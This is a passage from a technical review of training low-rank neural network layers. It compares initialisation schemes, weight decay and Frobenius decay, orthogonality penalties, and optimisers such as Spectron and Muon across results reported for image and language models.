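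The failure at 90 degrees fits the theory of the gradient step. If the factors cover none of the directions in which the gradient is strong, almost none of the gradient reaches them. A random start is nearly as bad, because a random 20-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space captures on average only 20/784, or 2.6%, of the squared length of any given vector. This corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees.

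The second test used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The convolutional layers started from weights trained on ImageNet, and only the three-layer classifier after them was low-rank. The group estimated the first gradient from 128 images. When they trained the whole network, the version with the chosen subspace came close to the dense network's accuracy, though it needed more epochs. The accuracy of the version with a random subspace never rose above chance.

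This failure is more serious than the one on Fashion MNIST, because here the group used small random batches and momentum, and the convolutional layers could also adapt. The classifier receives 4,608 inputs, so a random 20-dimensional subspace captures only 0.4% of a given direction.

The good result with the chosen subspace depends on the convolutional layers. When the group froze them and trained only the classifier, the low-rank classifier scored 5 to 10 points below the dense one. Doubling the number of directions from 20 to 40 narrowed the gap noticeably, but further doublings helped less and left a gap of about 2 to 3 points. Lost capacity probably explains some of the original shortfall, since more directions helped even with a good start. In the full network, the convolutional layers could apparently learn features that needed only 20 directions.

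These networks are also narrower than ordinary low-rank ones. A standard low-rank layer expands its output to full width, so the activation function acts on hundreds of values. In this design, the layers share one input matrix and one output matrix, and most activation functions act on only 20 values. The networks still match a dense network despite this restriction, which suggests that the task needs very few directions.

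Networks that start in random subspaces can still do well. Kamalakara and colleagues trained networks this way that came close to the dense results or beat them, but these networks had skip connections and much higher ranks, at 10% to 62% of full rank. At a rank ratio of 0.25, a random subspace captures a quarter of any given direction, the same share as at 60 degrees in the clothing experiment. The choice of subspace probably matters most when the rank is very low and no other path carries information past the layer.

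### Language models

The subspace theorem does not directly extend to language models. It requires K to be less than half the number of inputs, but in a language model K would be the number of possible tokens, usually tens of thousands. For a model of width 4096 with 32,000 tokens, 2K directions would fill the whole space. Alec Xu's group did not test transformers and lists attention layers as future work.

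A subspace fixed at the start might also become outdated. GaLore, for example, regularly switches to a new one. The factors of a low-rank layer can rotate too, but the first gradient may be a poor guide to the directions that matter much later in a language model's training.

Spectral initialisation works in language models, but much of the gap with dense models remains. Wei and colleagues used it in all their low-rank models, which still finished 0.08 to 0.12 nats behind the dense ones after training on the same number of tokens. They did not train the same large models from independently initialised factors, so its contribution at that scale is unknown. Glentis and colleagues, who initialised their factors at random, measured gaps of 0.10 to 0.16 nats with Adam. But they also factorised the attention layers, so the initialisation may not explain their somewhat larger gap.

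*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) bases an initialisation for dense language models on patterns found in trained ones. It analysed several GPT-2-style models that differed in size, language and training text, and found that the norms and effective ranks of their weight matrices followed similar patterns across layers and matrix types. A low-rank version could use these patterns to set the size of each layer's initial singular values, or to identify which layers need the most rank.

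Another approach uses μP, a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and the learning rate to a layer's dimensions. Janson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues that used μP to study factorised layers. In that study, layers with structured weight matrices could beat dense layers at equal compute.

Janson's group started from random factors and changed the optimiser. The updates they measured under AdamW kept growing for thousands of steps, so a well-scaled start alone would probably not prevent this growth.

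## Experiments on weight decay and other regularisers

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every training step. In a dense layer, it adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength. In a low-rank layer, the usual practice is to penalise the factors U and V separately, with (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), which favours different solutions from penalising their product.

### Why decay on the factors removes weak directions

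Take a single direction, so that the factors are two positive numbers u and v and the singular value is σ = uv. Since (u − v)² is never negative, u² + v² is at least 2uv, and therefore

(λ/2)(u² + v²) ≥ λσ.

The two sides are equal when u = v. Training can lower the penalty by making u and v more equal without changing their product, so the penalty on a singular value σ is effectively λσ, compared with (λ/2)σ² in a dense layer.

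With an added squared-error loss whose target is s, the factored version's objective, ½(s − σ)² + λσ, is lowest at σ = s − λ, or at zero if s is no larger than λ. The dense version's minimum is at σ = s/(1 + λ), which is positive whenever s is. The table applies both formulas to the earlier 4 by 4 target, with λ = 1 and factors wide enough to hold all four directions.

| Penalty | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ | σ₄ | Effective rank |
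|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| On the factors | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| On the whole matrix | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Srebro and Shraibman proved the general version in 2005. Among all pairs of factors with the same product, the smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) is the sum of the product's singular values, known as the nuclear norm.

The equations for gradient descent show how the weak directions disappear. Decay on balanced factors shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, but the gradient's effect on a singular value is proportional to its size. Together they give

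dσ/dt = 2σ(s − λ − σ).

A direction whose target is below λ can't grow, and one whose target is slightly above λ grows very slowly. With a target of 0.1 and λ = 0.05, early growth is half as fast as without decay. Ordinary decay therefore further slows weak directions, which already start slowly.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that these effects appear well before the end of a very long run. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between the factor penalty and the nuclear-norm penalty shrinks exponentially, provided the factors stay bounded, because decay shrinks the imbalance UᵀU − VᵀV, which training otherwise preserves. The paper also proves that the two penalised losses have matching local minima among matrices of rank at most r. These theorems don't directly cover AdamW, which applies decay separately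 from its adaptive step, but under simplifying assumptions AdamW settles where training on a penalised loss with a different λ would.

Khodak and colleagues checked this in a factorised ResNet20. With ordinary weight decay, the factor penalty stayed close to the nuclear norm throughout training, at several ranks and with both initialisations they tried.

Andriianov and colleagues, whose compression penalty puts the same pressure on dense layers, found that applying the penalty after the gradient step instead of before can change the results. In a test on recovering low-rank matrices from noise, this changed the error by on the order of a percent, compared with under 0.02% for ordinary weight decay. In a language model with 124 million parameters, the order made little difference at small learning rates.

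### Frobenius decay

Khodak's group proposed Frobenius decay, which penalises the product as if it were a dense matrix:

(λ/2)‖UVᵀ‖².

The penalty (λ/2)‖UVᵀ‖²_F has gradient λUVᵀV for U and λVUᵀU for V. With balanced factors, a singular value follows dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ − λσ), so it settles at the same value as in a dense weight. Weak directions still grow slowly at first, but decay no longer stops them from growing.

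If the learning rate times λ is 0.01 and the data contribute no gradient, one step of ordinary decay reduces every singular value by 2%. One step of Frobenius decay reduces a singular value of 4 by 8%, one of 1 by 2% and one of 0.1 by 0.2%. Khodak and colleagues call Frobenius decay the stronger penalty, but it is stronger only for singular values above 1 and is weaker for those below 1.

The calculation takes little compute because VᵀV and UᵀU are only r by r. For a 4096 by 4096 layer of rank 1024, it adds less than 0.1% to the layer's arithmetic if each step processes a million tokens.

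However, Frobenius decay depends only on the product, so unlike ordinary decay it leaves any imbalance between the factors in place.

### Large gains in image networks

In 2021, Khodak and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with 6.7% of the dense network's parameters. Frobenius decay lowered its error from 5.31% to 3.89%, which closes 68% of the gap to the dense network's 3.21%. At 1.7% of the parameters, the error fell only from 7.62% to 7.23%, a drop that closes 9% of the gap and is similar in size to the variation between runs.

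Kamalakara and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022, using the dense network's learning rate and half that rate. In the table below, the image results are accuracies, the last row gives perplexities, and rank is shown as a fraction of full rank.

| Network and data | Rank | Dense | Ordinary, full rate | Ordinary, half rate | Frobenius, full rate | Frobenius, half rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
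| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 81.08 | 72.59 | 73.12 | 79.79 | 79.84 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 81.08 | 77.56 | 78.22 | 81.61 | 81.35 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.3 | 76.39 | 74.90 | 75.11 | 75.77 | 75.22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 76.39 | 74.83 | 75.04 | 76.13 | 75.97 |
| GPT-2, LM1B | 0.62 | 37.67 | 39.01 | 38.87 | 39.20 | 38.78 |

With the better learning rate for each penalty, Frobenius decay closes 84% of the gap on CIFAR-100 at rank 0.1, and the low-rank network outperforms the dense one at rank 0.2. On ImageNet, it closes 52% of the gap at rank 0.3 and 81% at rank 0.5. Under ordinary decay, the ImageNet network does no better at the higher rank, as one would expect if decay were removing the extra directions.

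Frobenius decay doesn't help every image network. The next table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy for Khodak's low-rank ResNet32 and VGG19 with each scheme alone and with both. The dense ResNet32 scored 75.41% and the dense VGG19 scored 73.42%.

| Network | Parameters kept | Neither | Spectral initialisation | Frobenius decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 10% | 72.71 | 71.71 | 71.85 | 74.41 |
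| ResNet32 | 5% | 67.86 | 67.41 | 66.89 | 70.22 |
| ResNet32 | 2% | 61.08 | 60.79 | 55.31 | 61.40 |
| VGG19 | 10% | 62.32 | 63.77 | 64.07 | 65.61 |
| VGG19 | 5% | 54.97 | 58.51 | 59.34 | 60.10 |
| VGG19 | 2% | 42.80 | 45.02 | 45.73 | 46.43 |

On ResNet32, either scheme alone lowers accuracy, but the two together raise it. This pattern appears in all nine settings, including those on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), so it is unlikely to be chance, even though some of the differences are within the variation between runs. Frobenius decay alone lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 5.8 points on ResNet32, but raises it in eight of the nine settings on VGG19.

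The imbalance problem may explain why Frobenius decay needs spectral initialisation, which balances the factors at the start of training, but it doesn't explain why spectral initialisation alone hurts ResNet32, or why the Wide ResNet did equally well without it.

With Frobenius decay, the full-width factored ResNets scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the dense ones on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 to 2.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. A factored network with 56 layers scored 72.79% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.11% for the dense one with 110 layers.

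If Frobenius decay only restored the dense network's penalty, the full-width factorised networks should have matched the dense ones instead of beating them. Part of its benefit in low-rank networks may therefore come from training a product of factors with this penalty, regardless of rank. The remaining gap would be larger if low-rank networks were compared with full-width factorised networks trained with the same penalty, rather than with the ordinary dense network.

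Since these are test accuracies after many passes over the data, some of the gains may also come from less overfitting.

### Little or no gain in language models

In Kamalakara's GPT-2 model, the best run with Frobenius decay reached a perplexity of 38.78, and the best run with ordinary decay reached 38.87. The difference is 0.002 nats, or 7% of the gap to the dense model. At the full learning rate, Frobenius decay was slightly worse than ordinary decay.

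In earlier translation experiments, Khodak and colleagues applied Frobenius decay to the matrix products inside attention. This improved the translations of an uncompressed transformer, while ordinary weight decay had no effect or made them worse. The benefit disappeared when they factorised the linear and embedding layers and shrank the attention products.

They also tested BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. They trained it with LAMB, a relative of Adam designed for very large batches, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions. They compressed only the attention products, to half their usual rank. The table gives the F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers.

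| Training method | Full-size attention | Half-rank attention |
|---|---|---|
| LAMB with ordinary decay | 88.55 | 87.35 |
| LAMB with Frobenius decay in the loss | 88.16 | – |
| LAMB with separate Frobenius decay | 88.88 | 87.69 |

How the optimiser applies the penalty seems to matter. When Frobenius decay is part of the loss, LAMB rescales the penalty's gradient together with the data gradient. Subtracting the penalty's gradient separately, as AdamW does with ordinary decay, worked better. At half rank, this change recovered 0.34 of the 1.20 points lost to compression. Spectral initialisation, which the group also used with Frobenius decay, had minimal effect here. The gains are small, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs.

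Wei and colleagues tried Frobenius decay on low-rank feedforward layers in 2024, saw no clear benefit and went back to ordinary decay, but they give no figures for this test. Janson and colleagues used ordinary decay in 2026, tried strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 and reported the best result. A badly chosen decay strength therefore probably doesn't explain their poor results with AdamW, though they didn't compare ordinary decay with Frobenius decay.

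### Effective rank and the contrast between images and text

Kamalakara's group measured the effective rank of the product UVᵀ at the end of training, averaged it across layers, and found a pattern that may explain the contrast.

| Network | Ordinary decay | Frobenius decay |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.4 | 39.87 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.00 | 68.72 |
| Transformer, LM1B | 205.70 | 206.93 |

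Frobenius decay more than doubles the effective rank in the Wide ResNet, raises it by 18% in the ResNet-50 and barely changes it in the transformer. Its effect on performance is also largest in the Wide ResNet and smallest in the transformer, since a penalty that barely changes the singular values can do little to improve the network.

The group describes how strong directions grow and weak ones fall behind under ordinary weight decay. The largest singular value rises disproportionately, which lowers the effective rank. This fits the equation above, where a weak direction has to overcome λ before it can grow.

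This pattern comes from only three networks, which differ in architecture, data and rank as well as in effective rank. A low effective rank could also be a symptom of poor training. The pattern does not explain why ordinary weight decay had so little effect on the transformer.

The optimiser may explain part of the difference. Adam can take almost full-sized steps along weak directions, so decay should remove fewer of them. The number of passes over the data also differs. Once an image classifier fits its training examples, their gradients shrink, and decay can remove directions that the gradients no longer maintain.

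### Ordinary decay in attention layers

Researchers can use attention layers to study weight decay on low-rank factors in otherwise dense language models. Each attention head multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, and a value matrix by an output matrix. The rank of each product is at most the head's internal width, so these products are low-rank layers by design.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter language models on 10 billion tokens, with separate weight decay strengths for the attention and feedforward layers. The feedforward layers used ordinary dense matrices. The table shows some of their results, as test perplexities averaged over several seeds.

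| Feedforward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Stronger weight decay clearly lowered the rank of the attention products but had little effect on perplexity. A strength of 0.1 on the factors was slightly better than none, and 0.25 was worse than 0.1 by 0.003 to 0.008 nats. Some of these differences may be noise, since the standard errors in perplexity were 0.01 to 0.03. According to the paper's summary, low rank in attention can damage language models, but the damage was very small at these decay strengths.

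Weight decay mattered more in the dense feedforward layers, where raising it from 0 to 0.25 lowered the loss by about 0.03 nats. Using one decay strength for the whole network may therefore be a poor compromise, and the same could be true of a network that mixes dense and low-rank layers.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, training models of up to 4 billion parameters at various decay strengths. In their 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, the common default of 0.1 left the attention products close to the highest rank their factors allow, whereas Kobayashi's group had seen a noticeable reduction at that strength. A strength of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key products but barely changed that of the value–output products.

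If low-rank feedforward layers behave similarly, Frobenius decay has little to fix at the strengths Janson's group tried, which would be consistent with its weak results in language models.

Stronger decay can even lower the loss. When Han and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best strength was between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, and was 0.6 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. After 140 tokens per parameter, however, the default of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, so a strength tuned on short runs may be too high for long ones. The decay acted on all the weights in these runs, so they don't isolate its effect on the products.

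### The dispute over step size

Khodak's group has another explanation for the success of Frobenius decay. In a layer with normalised output, the larger the weights, the less each update changes their direction. The group calls η/‖W‖² the effective step size, where η is the learning rate. On this view, decay helps mainly by keeping the weights small so that the layer can keep learning. Frobenius decay penalises ‖W‖² directly, and in a low-rank ResNet20 it kept the effective step size higher than ordinary decay did.

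To test the idea, they trained the same network without decay, but rescaled the normalised layers after every step to match the norms from the Frobenius run. Training loss and test accuracy closely followed that run's. Controlling the norm was therefore enough to reproduce the benefit in this network, without the extra shrinkage that Frobenius decay applies to strong directions.

The rescaled run shows that Frobenius decay works by controlling the norm. But because the run had no ordinary decay, it put no pressure on weak directions, and we can't tell from it whether ordinary decay does worse because its steps are too small or because it removes useful directions.

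Kamalakara and colleagues reject the explanation that better performance comes from larger effective steps. They argue that, if it did, halving the learning rate should hurt performance, but they report that networks trained at half the rate performed at least as well.

Their own results only partly support the claim, which fails for three of the five networks trained with Frobenius decay. Those three did worse at half the rate, by 0.16 to 0.55 points. Another improved by 0.05 points, and the language model improved from 39.20 to 38.78.

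The runs with ordinary decay support the group's case better. All five networks improved at half the rate, when they should have done worse if their steps had been too small. Frobenius decay at half the rate also beat ordinary decay at the full rate every time, with 79.84% against 72.59% on CIFAR-100.

However, halving the learning rate is a crude test. Each gradient step slightly increases the norm of a normalised layer's weights and decay reduces it, so the weights settle at a smaller norm when the learning rate is lower. In a simple model of this balance under ordinary decay, the weights' change in direction per step is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, so halving η reduces that change by only about 29%.

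However, results with weaker ordinary decay suggest that pressure on weak directions is not the only problem. In the Wide ResNet with 6.7% of the parameters, Khodak's group reduced λ in proportion to the parameter count, by a factor of 15, and the error rose from 5.31% to 5.86%. The group reports that no strength of ordinary decay it tried matched Frobenius decay.

Both explanations may be partly right. Ordinary decay has a single coefficient, so a value high enough to keep the norm down also removes weak directions, while a value low enough to preserve them lets the norm grow. Frobenius decay controls the norm without removing weak directions. A direct test would train with ordinary decay and rescale the product of the factors to the norm from a Frobenius run. Neither group's comparison includes this test. If accuracy stayed low, the lost directions would be the cause.

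The step-size formula doesn't apply directly to LLaMA-style models, which could be another reason why language models gain so little from Frobenius decay.

### Orthogonality penalties

Sui, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *ELRT*, use a regulariser that pushes the columns of each factor A to be perpendicular and of length one, instead of shrinking the factor. The simplest version of the penalty is proportional to ‖AᵀA − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. They reason that the truncated SVD, which gives the best low-rank approximation, always has perpendicular directions, so a low-rank network should use them too.

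The convolutional layers have three parts: a thin matrix that reduces the number of channels, a small convolution, and another thin matrix that expands the channels again. The small convolution can absorb any change of coordinates in the thin matrices, so requiring their columns to be perpendicular doesn't change what the layer can represent. Any reduction in training loss must therefore come from easier training. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with half the usual arithmetic, penalising columns that weren't perpendicular lowered training loss and raised test accuracy.

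The table shows how CIFAR-10 accuracy depends on the weight of the penalty. The column headings give the reduction in arithmetic.

| Penalty weight | ResNet-20, 2× | ResNet-20, 3× | ResNet-56, 2× | ResNet-56, 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 91.48 | 90.68 | 92.82 | 93.28 |
| 0.001 | 91.73 | 90.95 | 93.96 | 93.67 |
| 1 | 91.78 | 91.09 | 93.87 | 93.64 |
| Dense network | 91.25 | 91.25 | 93.26 | 93.26 |

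Raising the weight on the orthogonality penalty from almost nothing to 0.001 adds about 0.3 points of accuracy in ResNet-20 and 0.4 to 1.1 points in ResNet-56. Raising it another thousandfold makes little difference. But two of the four low-rank networks already beat their dense counterparts with almost no penalty, so the penalty had little or no gap to close. Sui and colleagues cite earlier work in which orthogonality helped dense networks, so a fair comparison would train the dense baseline with the penalty too.

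Some of the smaller differences in the paper are probably noise. The group recommends a double penalty, ‖AᵀA − I‖² + ‖AAᵀ − I‖², over the simple one, and reports gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points in six of seven comparisons. But for a matrix with m rows and r columns, the two terms always differ by the constant m − r. The double penalty therefore has the same gradient as the simple one at twice the strength, and the table suggests that doubling the strength has little effect.

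On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with the double penalty scored 76.49% with 2.2 times less arithmetic and 75.32% with 2.9 times less, compared with 76.15% for the dense network. A vision transformer scored 78.0% with 1.7 times less arithmetic, compared with 77.9% for its dense version. These are good results for networks trained at low rank from the start, but the networks combined the penalty with a different kind of layer.

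The penalty can't be applied unchanged to a plain product UVᵀ. If both factors had perpendicular columns of length one, every nonzero singular value of the product would equal one, so the layer would scale all r of its directions equally. A low-rank layer would also need r trainable scales between U and Vᵀ, which would add very few parameters.

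## Experiments on the optimiser and learning rate

A better optimiser, like a better initialisation, can narrow only the optimisation gap. Most new optimisers for low-rank layers either limit how far UVᵀ can move in one step or make the step independent of how UVᵀ is factored into U and V.

### How Spectron limits each step

Janson and colleagues designed Spectron to prevent the oversized weight updates they had measured under AdamW. If a step changes the factors by ΔU and ΔV, the product changes by

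ΔW = ΔU Vᵀ + U ΔVᵀ + ΔU ΔVᵀ.

Let ‖·‖ stand for the spectral norm. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. So if ΔU and ΔV both have norms of at most ρ,

‖ΔW‖ ≤ ρ‖V‖ + ρ‖U‖ + ρ² ≤ ρ(‖U‖ + ‖V‖ + 1).

The last inequality holds because ρ² is no larger than ρ when ρ is below 1. To keep ‖ΔW‖ within the learning rate η, Spectron sets

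ρ = η/(‖U‖ + ‖V‖ + 1).

Each training step then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients for U and V and add each to a running average.
2. Orthogonalise both averages, which sets their singular values to about one. Five rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration do this using only matrix multiplications.
3. Estimate ‖U‖ and ‖V‖ by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose so that it turns towards the most stretched direction. Spectron keeps the vector from the previous step and does one round per step.
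4. Subtract ρ times each orthogonalised average from its factor.

Without the division by the factors' norms, this is Muon applied to U and V separately.

Suppose a rank-1 layer W = UVᵀ has two inputs and two outputs, with U = (2, 0) and V = (1, 0), so W has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Let the gradient G have rows (3, 4) and (4, 7). The gradient for U is GV = (3, 4), and the gradient for V is GᵀU = (6, 8). Orthogonalising a single column scales it to length one, so both gradients become (0.6, 0.8).

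With η = 0.04, ρ is 0.04/4 = 0.01. The new factors are (1.994, −0.008) and (0.994, −0.008). The change in W has a spectral norm of about 0.025, which is within the limit of 0.04. The 7 in the gradient has no effect because it belongs to H, the part that doesn't contribute to either factor's gradient.

Making both factors ten times as large would lower ρ to 0.0013 but leave the limit on ‖ΔW‖ at 0.04. With Muon at a fixed step of 0.01, the same change would raise the limit from 0.03 to 0.30.

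In practice, the limit is only approximate. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* that Newton–Schulz leaves most singular values between 0.7 and 1.3. Power iteration also tends to underestimate the norms, which makes ρ slightly too large. The method added at most 2.4% to the training time of low-rank AdamW, and it stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two.

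### Results at different ranks

Janson's group trained LLaMA-style models on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. In all the low-rank models, they factorised every matrix except the embeddings and used spectral initialisation. They tried nine learning rates and several weight decay strengths, and reported the best result for each method. The table gives validation losses for the smallest model, which has 94 million parameters at a rank ratio of 0.25 and 134 million when dense.

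| Training method | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, AdamW | 3.274 | 3.196 | 3.171 |
| Low-rank, self-guided | 3.240 | 3.207 | 3.187 |
| Low-rank, Spectron | 3.084 | 3.028 | 3.013 |
| Dense, Muon | 3.070 | 3.070 | 3.070 |

At a rank ratio of 0.25, Spectron lowers the loss by 0.190 nats compared with AdamW, which closes 93% of the gap to the dense network. At 0.4 and 0.5, the low-rank network reaches a lower loss than the dense one. Depending on the rank, at least 0.16 to 0.19 nats of the loss under AdamW was avoidable.

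These networks are less restricted than you would expect from their rank ratios. The group sets each matrix's rank to a fraction of its input dimension, so the feedforward matrix whose input is the wide hidden layer gets a much higher rank than the others. At a ratio of 0.25, the published parameter counts are consistent with a rank of 512 out of a possible 768 for this matrix. At 0.4 or 0.5, the same rule leaves its rank unrestricted. The network with a ratio of 0.5 also has about as many parameters as the dense one, so its lower loss doesn't show that a network can be compressed without doing worse.

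The network trained with AdamW at 0.5 has lost little capacity, yet its loss is 0.10 nats higher than the dense network's. Most of this gap probably comes from training, including the difference between AdamW and Muon.

Spectron doesn't work well at every rank. In a separate sweep of 1,800 steps, it reached a loss of 2.99 at a ratio of 0.4 and 3.00 at 0.25, but 3.75 at 0.125. Lost capacity is unlikely to explain the whole jump. When Mo and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model with LORO, lowering the rank from a quarter to an eighth of the width raised the loss by only 0.15 nats, and halving it again added 0.24. The models and data differ, but a jump of 0.74 nats looks more like the result of a failed run than of too little capacity.

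### How much of the gain comes from Muon

The dense baseline used Muon, while the ordinary low-rank baseline used AdamW. The difference of 0.204 nats between them at a ratio of 0.25 therefore reflects both factorisation and a weaker optimiser. The comparison doesn't include a dense AdamW run, which would help to separate the two effects. Glentis and colleagues, who used Adam for both kinds of network, found gaps of 0.10 to 0.16 nats on C4.

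Janson's group tested the two parts of Spectron separately on the 94-million-parameter model.

| Orthogonalised updates | Division by the factors' norms | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1042.02 | 6.95 |
| no | yes | 24.01 | 3.18 |
| yes | no | 20.95 | 3.04 |
| yes | yes | 20.26 | 3.00 |

The first row is plain stochastic gradient descent, which usually trains even dense transformers badly, so it is a poor baseline for judging how much harder low-rank training is. The third row is Muon on the factors. Dividing by the norms improves on it by only about 0.03 nats.

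Spectron reaches a loss of 3.00 in this test but 3.084 earlier at the same ratio, so the losses can't be compared directly. But if the 0.03 nats is typical, orthogonalisation accounts for more than four-fifths of Spectron's 0.19-nat lead over AdamW, and limiting the size of the product's update, which motivated the method, accounts for only a small part.

Muon equalises the updates to U and V, but this does not directly equalise the change in UVᵀ, so its success on separate factors is not obvious. Kang and colleagues prove that the singular values of the product still grow at nearly the same rate under an idealised version of Muon that starts from small factors. Simulations by Rhee and colleagues agree with this result. Kang's group also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model with LoRA and found that the singular values grew nearly evenly with Muon and less evenly with AdamW.

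Muon should help with weak directions, meaning those with small singular values. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) proves that the number of steps a simplified version of Muon needs to factorise a matrix doesn't depend on the matrix's condition number, which here is the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. For gradient descent and sign gradient descent, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to that ratio.

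Results on matrix factorisation are less favourable. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) factorised 100 by 100 matrices of rank 15 and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. The table gives the final errors.

| Condition number | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 125 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
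| 625 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 |

AdamW beat Muon at every condition number in the table, and gradient descent failed only at the highest. Muon won clearly only when the group required all entries of the factors to be non-negative. Most of these errors are too small to matter much for language models, whose training stops much earlier. But Muon isn't always the better optimiser for a product of two matrices, so part of its advantage in low-rank language models probably comes from whatever makes it effective in dense ones.

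Switching to Spectron also helps methods with other kinds of layers. In Janson's tests, it lowered CoLA's perplexity from 24.21 to 19.95 and ReLoRA's from 26.06 to 22.70. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) found that Muon variants generally beat AdamW in ReLoRA pre-training. All these methods train thin factors, so they might share the same difficulty, but the results would look the same if Spectron and the Muon variants were just better optimisers in general.

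### Matching a dense model at equal compute

Janson's group used Spectron to train the low-rank model of 454 million parameters that matched a dense model of 780 million. When trained with AdamW, the same low-rank model had a loss 0.18 nats higher, with a perplexity of 14.57 compared with 12.11 under Spectron.

With equal compute, the low-rank model trained for 14,878 steps and the dense model for 8,657, which at about a million tokens per step is 15.6 billion and 9.1 billion tokens. Janson and colleagues fitted a formula for low-rank loss as a function of model size and training tokens. According to this formula, the low-rank model's final loss would have been about 0.08 nats higher if it had trained on only as many tokens as the dense model. This estimate is rough, but it is close to the 0.093-nat gap that Wei and colleagues measured at equal tokens for a dense model of 729 million parameters.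 Spectron therefore probably leaves a gap at equal tokens, which the extra data closes.

The choice of dense baseline may also matter. It trained on about 12 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 and the low-rank model's 34. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a dense model of about 600 million parameters, which might do slightly better.

With equal compute, the low-rank model took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 8.6 for the dense model. It processed tokens about 1.4 times as fast, but had 1.7 times as many to process.

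To see how low-rank networks scale, the group ran 39 training runs with models of 47 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across four compute budgets, the model size with the lowest loss grew as C^0.479, where C is the budget in arithmetic operations. The group compared this with an exponent of 0.49 from Chinchilla, an earlier study of dense models. From the difference of 0.011, it projects that low-rank models trained with 10²⁶ operations could take up to 50% less computation to run than dense ones.

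The evidence for this projection is weak, because the largest budget in the fit was below 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the target. The calculation also assumes that the two growth laws have the same coefficient, which makes the saving 1 − C^(−0.011), where C is the budget. The result therefore depends on the unit used for C, and is 48% in operations but 24% in quadrillions of operations.

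The exponents alone determine only how the size ratio changes with compute. Between the largest budget in the fit and 10²⁶ operations, the size of the best low-rank model relative to the best dense one would fall by another 15%.

Even the difference between the exponents may be noise. The group's second fitting method gives an exponent of 0.45 for the same low-rank runs, and the gap between 0.45 and 0.479 is more than twice the gap between 0.479 and the dense value. The Chinchilla models also used different data and training methods. A dense sweep in Janson's own set-up would give a better comparison.

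### Following the set of rank-r matrices

Spectron controls the size of the update to the product W, but the update's direction still depends on how W is split into factors. Geometric methods start from W itself and move it in the direction that lowers the loss fastest among the small changes that keep its rank at r.

This direction is G − H, the part of the gradient that a low-rank layer can use. In the earlier 4 by 4 example, ordinary steps favoured the strong directions, whereas a geometric step multiplies every usable component by 1 and the four components of H by 0. A direction's weakness therefore no longer slows its start, and rescaling the factors does not change the step.

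Schotthöfer, Zangrando and colleagues (2022), in *Low-rank lottery tickets*, introduced dynamical low-rank training (DLRT), the method that writes W as USVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length one. Following G − H directly would require dividing by S, which becomes unstable when a singular value is close to zero. The method avoids this by splitting each training step into three parts:

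1. Combine U and S into K = US and take a gradient step on K, with V fixed.
2. Combine V and S into L = VSᵀ and take a gradient step on L, with the old U fixed.
3. Use the directions that the new K and L span as the new U and V, rewrite S in terms of them, and take a gradient step on S.

The group proves a bound on how far the result can drift from dense gradient descent with very small steps, and small singular values don't loosen it. But the proof assumes that the dense gradient lies almost entirely within the usable part, so the bound is of little use for layers where H is large.

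In results from 2022, some low-rank image networks were almost as accurate as dense ones. A ResNet-50 with 54% fewer parameters lost 0.56 points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. VGG16 lost 2.19 points with 86% fewer parameters. On handwritten digits, a small convolutional network with 89% fewer parameters scored 98.0%, compared with 99.2% for the dense version, so it made more than twice as many errors.

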